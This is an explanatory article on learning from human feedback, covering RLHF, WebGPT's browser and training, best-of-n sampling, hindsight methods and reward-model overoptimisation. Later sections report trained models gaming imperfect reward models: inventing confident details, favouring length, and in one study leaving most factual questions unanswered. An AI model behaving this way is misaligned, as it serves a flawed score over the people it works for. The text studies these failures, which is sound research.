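# Learning from Human Feedback Beyond Preference Ranking: WebGPT and Hindsight Methods

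## Ways of training a language model on human judgements

Methods for learning from human feedback adjust a language model using people's judgements of its output. In the most common form, a person reads two answers to the same question and marks the better one, and training makes answers like it more likely. Developers use these methods because much of what people want from an answer is easier to recognise than to write down as a rule. Two lines of research have changed what people provide or how training uses it. In *WebGPT* (2021), Nakano, Hilton and colleagues at OpenAI let a model search the web and quote its sources so that people could check an answer before judging it. Hindsight methods combine a finished answer with the feedback on it to make a new training example, often even when the answer was bad.

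### Predicting text and imitating people

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Given the tokens so far, it computes a probability for every token that could come next. Developers first train it on a very large body of text by adjusting its parameters, the numbers used to compute these probabilities, so that the token that actually came next gets a higher probability. To write, the model draws a token from these probabilities, appends it to the text and repeats. The probability of a whole answer, which papers write as π(answer), is the product of the probabilities of its tokens.

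A language model that has only been pretrained continues text, and an answer to a question is only one possible continuation. In the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) prompts Llama 3.1 405B Base with "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The model names George W. Bush, then continues with text about the governor of Florida, dated news items and encyclopaedia fragments. Tülu 3 405B, which has had further training, answers the same prompt in two sentences and stops. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) point out in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* that predicting the next token of a web page is a different objective from following a user's instructions.

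Fine-tuning means training a language model further on a smaller, chosen set of data. The simplest kind uses demonstrations. Labellers, who are paid to write or judge answers, do the task themselves, and the model trains on their work by predicting the next token, as in its original training. This is called behaviour cloning, or supervised fine-tuning when the data are example answers. The demonstrations for InstructGPT, which Ouyang and colleagues built at OpenAI, covered about 13,000 prompts.

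Imitation has weaknesses that more data may not fix. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) observe in *Learning to summarize from human feedback* that the training objective treats important errors, such as invented facts, the same as trivial ones, such as choosing a different synonym. It also trains the model to copy careless demonstrations as well as good ones. During training the model always continues text written by a human, but in use it continues its own text, including any mistakes. Nakano and colleagues add that imitation alone is unlikely to make a model much better than the people it copies.

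### Comparisons and the reward model

The standard recipe, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), usually begins with behaviour cloning and adds two stages. Labellers first make comparisons: they read answers to the same question and say which is better. Developers then train a reward model to predict these verdicts. They take a copy of the fine-tuned language model and replace its last layer with one that puts out a single number, the score r, for a whole answer. The scores relate to the verdicts through this formula:

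P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

When the reward model gives answers A and B equal scores, it predicts a 50% chance that a labeller prefers A. That chance rises to 73% if A's score is 1 higher, 88% if it is 2 higher, and 95% if it is 3 higher. The training loss for each comparison is −log of the probability that the model gave to the labeller's actual choice. When one answer leads by 1, the loss is 0.31 if the labeller picks it and 1.31 if the labeller picks the other, in which case the training step changes the two scores more. The loss depends only on the difference between scores, so the zero point is arbitrary. Stiennon and colleagues shifted their scores so that the human-written summaries in their data averaged zero.

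The formula predicts how often people prefer one output to another, which suits human judgements because people disagree. On a sample of summaries, Stiennon and colleagues' labellers agreed with the researchers 77% of the time, and the researchers agreed with one another 73% of the time.

### Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty

In the last stage, the model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes the high-scoring ones more probable. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) shows that if the algorithm maximises only the score, the optimal model gives all its probability to the highest-scoring text, or shares it among several that tie. The model would collapse in this way even if the score captured human preferences perfectly.

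Developers therefore subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting model, the model as it stood before this stage, which papers write as π_ref. The penalty uses the KL divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution has moved from another. It is the average, over answers that the new model writes, of log(π(answer)/π_ref(answer)). With natural logarithms its unit is the nat, and it is zero when the two models agree. The full objective is:

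average reward − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

The number β sets how much reward the model needs to offset the penalty for a given departure. According to Stiennon and colleagues, the penalty keeps the model's answers varied and also keeps them close to the kind of text on which the reward model trained. The second effect matters because a reward model only approximates the labellers' judgements. If training pushes its score high enough, the quality that the score is meant to measure levels off or falls, a problem called overoptimisation.

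For any one question, the best possible π under this objective has a simple form:

π(answer) = π_ref(answer) · exp(r(answer)/β) / Z

Here Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to one. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) briefly proves this result by rewriting the objective as β log Z minus β times the KL divergence between π and the distribution just given. Z does not depend on π, and a KL divergence has its minimum, zero, when its two distributions are the same.

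Suppose someone asks why the sky is blue, and the starting model has only three possible answers. The first, with probability 60%, is that the sky reflects the sea, which is false. The second, with probability 30%, is something vague about sunlight and air. The third, with probability 10%, is that air scatters blue light more than red. The reward model scores these answers 0, 1 and 2. At β = 1 the weights are 0.6 × 1 = 0.60, 0.3 × 2.72 = 0.82 and 0.1 × 7.39 = 0.74. Dividing each weight by their sum, 2.15, gives the second row of the table.

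| | Sea (r = 0) | Vague (r = 1) | Scattering (r = 2) | Average reward | KL, in nats |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 60% | 30% | 10% | 0.50 | 0 |
| β = 1 | 28% | 38% | 34% | 1.06 | 0.30 |
| β = 0.5 | 7% | 27% | 66% | 1.59 | 1.06 |
| β = 0.1 | under 0.01% | 0.01% | 99.99% | 2.00 | 2.30 |

Labellers prefer the vague answer to the sea answer with odds of 2.72 to 1. At β = 1, the optimum multiplies the model's own odds of giving the vague answer rather than the sea answer by the same factor. Halving β squares the factor.

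The formula does not depend on whether an answer is true. If labellers had liked the sea story best, so that the scores were 2, 1 and 0, the same formula at β = 1 would have raised the probability of that false answer from 60% to 83%. The formula also cannot raise an answer's probability from zero, and an answer that is very rare under the starting model may never come up during training to receive a score. This is one reason WebGPT needed demonstrations. An ordinary language model does not know the commands that operate a text-based browser, so labellers would have had almost nothing to compare.

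In practice, training only approximates this optimum. Developers can also use the reward model without reinforcement learning, by sampling n answers and keeping the one that scores highest (best-of-n, or rejection sampling). Direct preference optimisation, which Lambert describes at length, aims at the same optimum but trains the language model directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model.

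Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) worked well enough to become standard. Labellers preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3 with 175 billion. Ouyang and colleagues cautioned that the training had fitted the model to the stated preferences of a particular group, mostly their labellers and themselves, and not to human values at large. Lambert describes RLHF as now one part of a longer process that also includes supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning on tasks, such as mathematics, where the reward comes from verifying the result.

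### What a comparison leaves out

A labeller who prefers the scattering answer to the sea answer has probably noticed that the sea story is wrong. The comparison data includes only the verdict, so the reward model has to learn from thousands of verdicts which features of the answers influenced the labellers.

A model trained on human judgements may learn to favour the wrong qualities. Stiennon and colleagues found that their model had learned to write longer summaries, and that length accounted for about a third of the advantage their larger model gained from human feedback over supervised training alone. Readers may have wanted the extra coverage or just been impressed by the length, and their judgements alone don't show which.

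The scores also don't record how serious a fault is, because the gap between two answers' scores reflects only how often labellers prefer one to the other. If 95% of labellers reject one answer for a clumsy sentence and 95% reject another for a dangerous mistake, the formula puts both about 2.9 points below the answers they were compared with. A serious error that no labeller notices doesn't lower an answer's score.

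When a person compares two answers, the better one may still be poor, and the comparison does not show what a good answer would look like.

Tayal, Sharma and colleagues (2026) survey feedback given in words in *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning*. They rank training methods by how much of a judgement the training signal preserves, from full written criticism, which preserves the most, to comparisons reduced to a single number. They think the information lost in comparisons is increasingly justified because comparisons are easy to collect in bulk, especially now that other models can make them.

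Other kinds of feedback supply some of the information that a comparison leaves out. A demonstration supplies the remedy, since the labeller writes the correct answer, such as one that explains the blue sky by scattering. A checkable reference is an extract from a web page shown beside the answer. It adds no detail to the labeller's verdict but gives the labeller better grounds for it. Where a question has one right answer, a program can replace the labeller. *The Wisdom of Hindsight Makes Language Models Better Instruction Followers* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2023) uses puzzles such as counting the fruits in a list that also contains a clarinet and a violin, and a script tests whether the model's result is correct. No such script exists for most questions that people ask. A templated verdict turns a judgement into a stock phrase, such as "a bad answer", that the model can read as text,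 but it holds no more information than the judgement itself. A critique is free-form writing, such as "The sky is blue over deserts too, so it can't be the sea; explain scattering." This example gives both a reason and a remedy, but it takes more work to write than a tick beside the better answer.

### Hindsight

The word "hindsight" came into this field from robotics. *Hindsight Experience Replay* (Andrychowicz, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) begins with the example of a hockey player whose shot misses to the right of the net. A standard reinforcement learning algorithm learns almost nothing from the miss, even though the same shot would have scored if the net had been further to the right.

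Their algorithm exploits this. Suppose a robot arm has to push a box to a target point and the box stops ten centimetres short. The algorithm stores the attempt twice, as a failure to reach the target and as a success at reaching the point where the box stopped. Both records are true, because the target influences which movements the arm makes but not how the box responds to them. The network that controls the arm takes the target as an input, so over many attempts it learns which movements lead to which points, eventually including the points the experimenters care about.

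Hindsight replay helped a lot on tasks where success was rare. In a toy task, the program had to turn a row of n bits into a target pattern by flipping one bit at a time, with no sign of progress until the whole row matched. A 40-bit row has about a trillion possible patterns, far too many for blind search. A standard algorithm solved rows of up to 13 bits, and adding hindsight replay raised the limit to 50. On three simulated robot tasks (pushing a box, sliding a puck, and picking up and placing a box), the base algorithm solved none, while the version with hindsight replay solved all three almost perfectly. Adding more than eight substitute goals for each real one made the results worse, because attempts stored with their real goals became too small a share of the data.

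Hindsight relabelling assumes that, for any outcome, one can identify a goal that it satisfies. This is easy when the goal is a box's position in a simulator, because the simulator records that position. There is no such record of which instruction a paragraph of text fulfils, so a labeller, a script or another model has to decide, and the quality of the relabelled example depends on that decision.

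Work on language models uses "hindsight" for three different operations. Hindsight relabelling changes the instruction and keeps the output, as the robot method does. If a model was told to answer correctly and answered wrongly, the training example becomes a request for a wrong answer, paired with that answer. Zhang and colleagues use this method. Feedback conditioning keeps the question and adds a verdict to the text beside the answer. The model learns what answers look like given a good or bad verdict, and users then ask for answers with a good verdict. Chain of Hindsight works this way. In the third operation, re-judging, the model recomputes the probability of each token in its earlier answer with the feedback in its context. It then trains to make those revised predictions without the feedback, a procedure called self-distillation.

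Relabelling and conditioning sometimes differ little. The instruction "Give a wrong answer" also serves as a judgement that the answer is wrong, so when the only feedback is right or wrong, the two methods train on very similar text.

WebGPT still relies on human comparisons between answers. Nakano and colleagues collected about 21,500 and trained their final reward models on about 16,000 of them. Labellers also gave more detailed annotations, but training used only their overall verdict (better, worse or equally good), with a tie counted as a 50% preference for each answer. WebGPT adds about 6,000 demonstrations of people answering questions with a text-based browser. It also adds references, which the model quotes while it browses so that a labeller can judge an answer's accuracy without researching the question from scratch.

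## WebGPT: how the browser, the training and the tests worked

WebGPT is a version of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, further trained to research questions on the web. Nakano and colleagues built it in three sizes, with 760 million, 13 billion and 175 billion parameters. They used Microsoft's Bing to find pages and trained the model to choose search terms, decide what to read, and write an answer. Most of the questions came from ELI5, a dataset of questions posted on the Reddit forum "Explain Like I'm Five".

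### One question through the browser

GPT-3 handles only text, so the researchers wrote a text-only browser. At each step, a program gives the model a written description of the browser's current state, and the model writes one command. The program then carries out the command and describes the new state.

In one example from the paper, the question is "How can I train the crows in my neighborhood to bring me gifts?" The model has already searched for ways to train crows, clicked on a page called "Gifts From Crows", quoted from that page and returned to the search results. The description for the fifth step begins with the question and the quotation, according to which crows and their relatives are the only animals known to give gifts to people. It then gives the four past actions, the title of the current page, the scrollbar position and the visible part of the search results. It ends with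 the number of actions left, 96 out of 100, and a prompt for the next action.

The model can reply with any of these commands:

| Command | What the program does |
|---|---|
| Search | Sends the model's search terms to Bing and shows the results |
| Click | Opens the link with the given number |
| Find in page | Scrolls to the next place where the given text occurs |
| Quote | Saves the given text as a reference, if it appears on the page |
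| Scroll up, scroll down, top | Moves around the page |
| Back | Returns to the previous page |
| End: answer | Stops browsing and starts the writing of the answer |
| End: nonsense or controversial | Stops without an answer |

The program ignores any other text, but still deducts an action for it.

The model has no memory between steps, so everything it knows about the session is in the description. In the crow example, it can still see the sentence it quoted, but it would have to click the link again to read the rest of the page. The people who demonstrated the task used a graphical version of the same browser, which didn't list past actions because people remember what they have just done.

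When the model quotes a passage, the program stores the extract with the page's title and domain. It checks that the words are on the page, ignoring capitals and spacing, so the model can't invent a quotation, though it can choose a misleading one. Browsing stops when the model ends it, when the actions run out, or when the quotations reach a maximum total length. If there is at least one quotation, the program shows the model only the question and the numbered extracts, and the model writes its answer from these, citing them by number. For one published answer, on why society treats certain words as "bad", the model had five extracts, three of them from a single Vermont Public Radio page, and cited two.

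The browser also had to keep the model from copying answers that people had already written. The ELI5 questions came from Reddit, so a search could easily lead to the original thread. Nakano and colleagues explain in an appendix that the browser therefore removed all search results and links to Reddit and to Quora, another question-and-answer site. It also replaced a page with an error message if the page shared a run of ten words with the question or with the Reddit answer used for testing. The crow question is thirteen words long, so the filter would have blocked any page that repeated it in full.

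### What people supplied and what each method optimised

Labellers recorded 6,209 demonstrations and made 21,548 comparisons, nearly all on ELI5 questions. A demonstration took about 15 minutes on average and a comparison about 10, for a total of roughly 1,550 hours of demonstrating and 3,600 hours of comparing. For each comparison, the labeller also checked whether the references supported the claims.

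The researchers used these data in four ways, with separate questions for each kind of training.

Behaviour cloning raises the probability that the model assigns to the command the demonstrator gave in each browser state and to the final answer they wrote. The researchers stopped this training when the reward model's scores for the model's answers stopped improving, which was usually after the model had become best at predicting demonstrations it had not seen. The two measures differ because a model can get worse at predicting exactly what a person would type and still write better answers.

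The reward model learns to predict the labellers' judgements, as in the standard recipe, but it scores each answer together with its references. Its input includes the extracts that the answer relies on, but not the searches or the pages that WebGPT read and did not quote. An answer that leaves out contrary evidence can therefore score as well as one for which none exists.

For reinforcement learning, the researchers used PPO (proximal policy optimisation), an algorithm that limits how far each update can change the model's probabilities. It started from the cloned model and maximised

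average score of the final answer − 0.02 · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

where π_ref is the cloned model and the KL divergence adds up over every token of the session, browsing included. After each full session the model also wrote 15 more answers from the same quotations. Writing the answer affected the score slightly more than browsing did, although it took far fewer steps, and this extra practice roughly halved the number of sessions that training needed.

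The penalty was weak. By the end of training, the largest model (175B) had moved about 12 nats from the cloned model, which reduced its reward by only 0.24 points. Training to the optimum of this objective would have multiplied a session's odds by e^50 for each additional point its answer scored. The researchers restrained the model mainly by stopping early. They set a limit on the KL divergence, used human ratings to choose between a couple of limits for the 175B model, and ended that run after 18 rounds of PPO.

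In best-of-n, the model answers the question n times, each time in its own browsing session, and the reward model picks the highest-scoring answer. This doesn't change the model's parameters. The average score of the chosen answer rises with n, and so does the compute needed. WebGPT used n = 4, 16 and 64.

### How the answers compared with people's

For the main tests, the researchers combined behaviour cloning with best-of-n and left out reinforcement learning. They sampled more answers per question from larger models: 4 from the 760M model, 16 from the 13B model and 64 from the 175B model.

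On held-out ELI5 questions, labellers preferred the 175B best-of-64 model's answers to the demonstrators' 56% of the time, counting ties as half. They followed the same procedure as for the training comparisons, so this test measures success by the criteria the reward model had learned. The model's advantage was in overall usefulness. According to OpenAI's summary of the project, its answers were about as factually accurate as the demonstrators'.

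Nakano and colleagues take the 56% win rate over the demonstrators as a sign that human feedback was essential, because a model that only imitates people should not beat them. They allow that a model averaging over many people's habits may be an exception, since it may make fewer careless mistakes than any one of them. Another of their results makes this unlikely to explain the 56%. Labellers preferred the best-of-64 answers to single answers from the cloned model 68% of the time. In the reward model's units, 56% is a lead of 0.24 points and 68% is a lead of 0.75. If such leads add up, as the reward formula assumes, the cloned model was about half a point behind the demonstrators and would have won only 37% of comparisons with them. Using human feedback to choose among 64 answers made up the difference.

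A second test compared WebGPT's answers with the highest-voted Reddit answers. These seldom have citations, so the researchers removed WebGPT's citations and references. They also hired new labellers who had not seen the detailed criteria, gave them about a page of instructions, and asked them to check doubtful claims with a search engine. These labellers preferred WebGPT's answers 69% of the time. An earlier system by Krishna and colleagues, which used much less computing power, had been preferred to the same kind of answer 23% of the time.

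The researchers trust the 69% less than the 56%. Facts are hard to check without references. WebGPT's style differs from Reddit's, so labellers could often have told which answer was which. Some Reddit answers depended on links that labellers were told not to open, and many ELI5 questions had only a few low-effort replies.

The third test used TruthfulQA, a set of short questions that some people answer wrongly because of a common misconception. Human raters found 75% of the best model's answers true, and 54% both true and informative. A reply such as "I have no comment" counts as true but uninformative. GPT-3 gave that reply to 49% of the questions when its prompt encouraged caution, while WebGPT almost always attempted an answer. Every WebGPT model beat every GPT-3 model on both measures, though an automatic metric scored GPT-3's answers and people scored WebGPT's. All the models did worse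 than humans. When asked what happens if you smash a mirror, WebGPT answered that you might cut yourself or anger bystanders, but also that the power of thought can make a wish come true. Some of its errors, including this one, came from quoting unreliable pages.

A smaller experiment measured what browsing added on its own. The researchers trained GPT-3 to give short answers to trivia questions, with or without seeing an answer from the cloned 175B WebGPT model. Its accuracy was 58.7% without that answer and 69.5% with it. On questions that didn't overlap with the trivia dataset's training set, accuracy rose from 39.0% to 52.4%.

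### Why best-of-64 beat reinforcement learning

Best-of-64 and reinforcement learning used the same reward model and started from the same cloned model. Labellers preferred the best-of-64 answers to the cloned model's 68% of the time, but preferred the reinforcement-learning model's answers only 58% of the time. Solving the reward formula for the difference in scores gives log(p / (1 − p)), which converts these preferences into reward points:

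| 175B model | Preference over the cloned model | Lead in points | KL from the cloned model | Sessions per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning | 58% | 0.32 | about 12 nats | 1 |
| Best-of-64 | 68% | 0.75 | at most 3.2 nats | 64 |

In the scaling experiments, doubling the number of demonstrations raised the cloned model's score by about 0.13 points, and doubling its parameters raised it by about 0.09, though that trend was noisier. At those rates, matching the 0.75-point gain from best-of-64 would take more than 50 times as many demonstrations, or a model over 300 times as large. The reward model benefited more from extra comparisons than from extra parameters. Doubling the comparisons raised its accuracy by about 1.8 percentage points, while doubling the parameters raised it by about 0.4. For a fixed amount of computing per question, some use of best-of-n usually improved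 results, but beyond a certain n, a larger model was a better use of the computing.

Nakano and colleagues suggest several reasons why best-of-n won, but their experiments don't separate the effects of each. One is that best-of-64 uses far more computing power on each question. Another is that it chooses among finished answers. A model can't know before it clicks whether a page will be useful, and the reinforcement-learning model has to answer from whatever it found in its one session, while best-of-64 can discard the sessions that went badly. OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart's law*, a post on the mathematics of best-of-n, also points to the extra browsing, and adds that even best-of-4 gave a significant improvement. The result therefore compares a model that runs once per question with a method that uses 64 times as much computing power. Reinforcement learning can still help when little computing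 power is available for answering.

The reward model may also have suited best-of-n better. Most of its training answers came from cloned models, with or without best-of-n, so fewer of them resembled the answers that reinforcement learning produces. Reinforcement learning also has many settings to tune, and each round of training took several hours. The cloned model needed tuning as well. Carefully choosing how long to train it and how randomly to sample from it removed much of the advantage that reinforcement learning had first shown over it.

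Later theory adds a reason unrelated to browsing. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) proves that a reward model that ranks every answer correctly is always optimal for best-of-n, but can be worse than a less accurate one for reinforcement learning. Best-of-n uses only the order of the scores, while reinforcement learning also depends on their sizes, which determine how strongly each answer changes the model.

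Combining the two methods hardly helped, as sampling 64 answers from the reinforcement-learning model was not much better than sampling 64 from the cloned model. Nakano and colleagues suspected that reinforcement learning had made the answers less varied, which reduces the benefit of choosing the best of many. Bagirov, Arkhipov and colleagues (2025), in *The Best of N Worlds*, observed this effect in a model that writes code. Reinforcement learning raised the share of problems it solved in one attempt from 21.1% to 25.7%, but the share it solved at least once in 128 attempts fell from 54.1% to 51.6%. The rewards in their study came from running tests on the code, so a flawed reward model did not contribute to the drop. The WebGPT researchers had proposed adapting reinforcement learning to best-of-n as future work, and Bagirov and colleagues did so with an objective that rewards a group of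 attempts according to its best member. This improved the best result in a group by up to 3.7 percentage points over other training methods.

Best-of-n does not always outperform reinforcement learning. *Symbolic Graphics Programming with Large Language Models* (2025) trained a model to write code that draws pictures, and reinforcement learning raised the score at every n tested. The advantage shrank as n grew, but by extrapolation, a version saved early in training would need between 1 million and 100 million samples to match later versions. Best-of-n is still used, and Lambert notes that the "Pro" tiers of chat products, which spend extra computing power on a query, often rely on related techniques.

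### How far each method moved the model

The KL figures in the table look odd next to the results, since best-of-64 gained more than twice as much while moving the model about a quarter as far. Its KL divergence has a simple formula. Rank all the answers that the model might write by their score, and let u be the fraction that a given answer beats. Choosing the best of n multiplies the probability of an answer at rank u by n·u^(n−1). For n = 64 this factor is 64 for the very best answers and practically zero for an average one. The average of its logarithm, taken over the answers that best-of-n picks, is

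log n − (n − 1)/n

This comes to 4.16 − 0.98, or about 3.2 nats, for n = 64, and 0.6 for n = 4. The calculation assumes that no two answers tie, and *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) proves that in general the formula gives an upper limit. This limit grows with the logarithm of n, so best-of-n can't move a model very far. Reaching the 12 nats of the reinforcement-learning run would take about 440,000 browsing sessions per question.

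KL divergence counts every change in the model's behaviour, including changes that don't affect the score, such as a new habit in phrasing search terms. So reinforcement learning didn't necessarily optimise the reward four times as hard. OpenAI's post puts this as "not all nats are equal". Irrelevant changes accumulate during reinforcement learning because each update builds on the one before, whereas best-of-n changes the probabilities only according to the score.

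### When a higher score stops meaning a better answer

Both methods are open to overoptimisation because a reward model's score reflects the quality of an answer plus some error. The highest-scoring of 64 answers is probably good, but the reward model has probably overrated it too. If quality and error follow bell curves of the same width, only half of the winner's lead in score is real. More optimisation still improves answers in this simple case, but by less than the rise in their scores. The problem gets worse when optimisation reaches answers unlike any in the reward model's training data. For example, if longer answers were better in that data, the reward model may keep rewarding length even when answers become too long for readers.

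The WebGPT researchers allowed for this by training a second reward model, the validation model, on different comparisons. The original reward model picked the best of n answers, and the validation model scored the pick. An answer that had won through a quirk of the first model would usually get a lower score from the second. To reduce the sampling needed, they generated one large batch of answers per question and averaged over every group of n within it. With three answers and n = 2, for example, there are three pairs. The original model's top answer is picked in two of them and its middle answer in one, so their validation scores get weights of 2/3 and 1/3.

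The validation model's scores predicted labellers' preferences well for best-of-n up to 64. The researchers expected the scores to become too optimistic at much larger n, because the validation model shares some errors with the reward model used to choose answers, and choosing from enough samples would favour answers that both models overrate. They relied on the validation model only when evaluating models that had not been trained with reinforcement learning.

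Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured what happens as a language model is optimised further and further against a reward model. Human labels would have been too expensive, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters instead and called its score the gold reward. They had this model label 100,000 pairs of answers, then used the labels to train smaller "proxy" reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. When they optimised a language model against each proxy, the gold reward rose at first and later fell, while the proxy's score kept rising.

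With d for the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, two formulas fit the gold reward closely:

best-of-n: R = d(α − β·d)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β·log d)

Here α sets how fast quality improves at the start, and β sets how strongly overoptimisation reduces the gain. Both depend on the method and the proxy. With the illustrative values α = 1 and β = 0.2, the best-of-n curve peaks at d = 2.5, or 6.25 nats, with a gain of 1.25, which falls to 0.8 at 16 nats. Gao and colleagues settled on the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it then predicted the results up to n = 60,000. Larger proxies had a smaller β, so they withstood more optimisation. More comparisons also helped, but with fewer than about 2,000 the proxies were hardly better than chance. A larger language model gained less from optimisation, but its quality peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

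In these experiments, reinforcement learning again used far more KL than best-of-n for the same improvement. But at equal proxy scores, Gao and colleagues found the two methods much more alike, and reinforcement learning eventually reached the higher gold reward. Because their task involved no browsing, much of best-of-64's advantage in WebGPT probably came from the web and that particular training run, not from a general difference between the two methods. They also found that a KL penalty didn't improve quality at a given distance from the starting model. It had the same effect as stopping early, which the WebGPT researchers had mostly relied on, although Gao and colleagues warned that this finding might depend on their settings. In a footnote, they report similarly shaped curves for WebGPT itself.

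### What later work confirmed and changed

The rise and fall also occurs without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) examined direct preference optimisation and similar methods, using GPT-4's verdicts to measure quality. Gao and colleagues' reinforcement-learning formula fitted the results well, but so did a plain quadratic in d, so the evidence supports the general shape more strongly than that exact formula.

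Gao and colleagues had found no neat rule for the effect of the number of comparisons. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one: the achievable gain grows roughly as

√min(log M, K)

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL divergence allowed. The logarithm comes from a fact about picking winners. If quality follows a bell curve, the best of m answers beats the average by about √(2 log m) standard deviations, and M comparisons can only identify good answers among those they cover. Once K exceeds log M, further movement brings no more real improvement and risks overoptimisation.

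They tested the rule with up to 300,000 comparisons, labelled by a 70-billion-parameter reward model, and up to 8,192 samples per question. It explained 97% to 99% of the variation in peak quality when the labels had no noise. Plain log M did nearly as well, and for the smallest proxy the difference was not statistically significant. Under either rule, returns diminish quickly. Doubling WebGPT's 16,000 training comparisons would raise √log M by only about 3.5%. The paper tested best-of-n and an idealised substitute for reinforcement learning that reweights existing samples, so the rule still needs checking on models trained with reinforcement learning.

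Wang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, did run this experiment, on models with 1 to 2 billion parameters and with a KL penalty. The gold reward levelled off and never fell more than 0.1 standard deviations below its peak. They credit the penalty, and the decline was larger in a run with a looser one. This is compatible with the earlier curves, since a model that the penalty holds near the peak never reaches the downward slope. But even without a collapse, between 41% and 66% of the increase in the proxy's score had no matching increase in gold reward. Training the proxy on more comparisons helped here too. With best-of-64, the unmatched share was 42% with 5,000 comparisons, 25% with 20,000 and 17% with 80,000.

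Wang and colleagues asked the models about 300 studies, laws, towns and other things that do not exist. Neither of their two proxies could check facts, but one gave higher scores to confident detail. Models trained against it invented details in 97% to 100% of cases, up from 83% and 95% before reinforcement learning. The other proxy favoured answers that seemed diligent, such as those explaining how to look something up. Models trained against that one invented much less, but they also left 67% and 98% of ordinary factual questions unanswered. WebGPT's reward model at least received the quoted extracts along with the answer, while these proxies received only the answer.

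In the experiments by Gao, Aouad and Wang and their colleagues, the gold reward is correct by definition. The experiments therefore measure how far a learned score departs from the judge that supplied its labels, not the judge's own mistakes. Gao and colleagues call this the main limitation of their work, because real labellers sometimes choose an answer that only appears to be what they want. A reward model that predicted such labellers perfectly would reproduce their mistakes, and neither a validation model nor a KL penalty would reveal them.

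## What WebGPT's labellers could and could not judge

Fifty-six contractors supplied WebGPT's demonstrations and comparisons. Nakano and colleagues hired ten of them through the freelance site Upwork and 46 through Surge AI, a data-labelling company. Most had at least an undergraduate degree. Applicants watched a video, read detailed instructions and did a paid trial of a few hours, which the researchers checked by hand. Pay was hourly, so nobody earned more by rushing. Five people produced about half of the data, averaging roughly 2,800 demonstrations and comparisons each, so the reward model could easily have learned their particular habits of judgement.

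### The comparison procedure

The full procedure had seven steps:

1. Read the question, and flag it if it makes no sense or should not have an answer. A flag ends the comparison.
2. Read the first answer and its references.
3. Rate the trustworthiness of each reference that the answer relies on.
4. Mark each claim in the answer for how well supported it is and how relevant it is to the question.
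5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 for the second answer.
6. Compare the answers on several scales: how much unsupported and irrelevant information they contain, how useful their information is at each level of support, and how coherent they are.
7. Weigh everything up and say which answer is more useful overall.

Each comparison scale had five points, from "A much better" to "B much better". For the final rating, the instructions told labellers to use their best judgement but gave a rough order of priority. Unsupported information came first, then whether the answer dealt with the core question, then additional helpful information. Coherence and citation errors came next, and irrelevant information usually came last. An answer that only partly answered the question could therefore be rated above a complete one that included an unsupported claim.

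For most of the project, labellers had to complete the full procedure in only 10% of comparisons. In the rest, they had to give only the final rating. Towards the end, the researchers made the ratings for unsupported information and coherence compulsory in every comparison. They also dropped the question flags, which they thought labellers were overusing.

Training used only the final rating, and "much better" counted the same as "better". The researchers also tried training the reward model to predict some of the other annotations, but this did not significantly improve its accuracy on unseen comparisons. They still thought the idea was promising. The test measured only how well the reward model predicted final ratings, so if a labeller used an annotation to flag a fault but disregarded that fault in the final rating, learning from the annotation could not raise the measured accuracy.

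### Supported claims and true claims

Under the instructions, labellers judged whether each claim was supported, meaning that a reliable reference or common knowledge backed it. They did not have to find out whether it was true or do any research of their own. A labeller following the instructions would pass a false claim if a respectable page made the same mistake, and would mark down a true claim if neither the references nor common knowledge backed it.

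Nakano and colleagues chose this standard because they thought people could apply it well. Claims can be technical, subjective or vague, and checking one from scratch may take expertise that the labeller lacks. Comparing a claim with a quoted passage is much easier. It is also easier to write an unambiguous procedure for this, which makes labellers agree more often and reduces the data needed for training. References also help users, who can follow a source and judge it for themselves. Jacob Hilton, one of the project's leaders, told the science writer Chris Patrick in *AI Safety Concepts Writeup* that if people can't tell whether an answer is true, they can't give the right feedback, and the model goes on making the same errors.

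*A Critical Evaluation of Evaluations for Long-form Question Answering* (Xu, Song and colleagues, 2023) examined the written reasons that some WebGPT labellers gave for their verdicts. One comment shows the standard working as intended. An answer had called pi bonds the weakest kind of bond, and the labeller objected that the sources only described them as weaker than sigma bonds. The labeller could catch this by reading carefully, without knowing any chemistry, but careful reading would not have revealed a mistake about pi bonds in the source itself.

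WebGPT did very well by this standard. In *Understanding Retrieval Augmentation for Long-Form Question Answering*, Chen, Xu and colleagues (2023) had three people check each sentence of its answers to 100 ELI5 questions against the extracts it had collected. They found 95% of the sentences fully supported, 2% partly supported and 3% unsupported. Only about 32 of the 649 sentences were not fully supported, so at least two-thirds of the answers contained no such sentences. When other models wrote answers from the same extracts, 85% of GPT-3.5's sentences were fully supported, as were 61% of those from Alpaca, a much smaller open model. Chen and colleagues suggest that WebGPT benefited from being trained with documents provided, though the three models differ in other ways too. On a sample of 20 questions, WebGPT's extracts contained enough information for an answer 85% of the time, compared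 with 50% for the demonstrators' extracts.

The labellers' judgements do not measure whether an answer is true. To see what specialists would look for, Xu and colleagues hired people with degrees in seven fields, including biology, law and history, to compare answers in their own subjects. They analysed 50 of the experts' explanations and 50 from WebGPT's labellers. The experts mentioned factual accuracy 36 times and the labellers 20 times. Completeness decided the experts' choice 12 times and the labellers' choice 6 times. The labellers more often based their choice on conciseness or specific detail, which a non-specialist can judge. Both groups cared most about how easy an answer was to understand.

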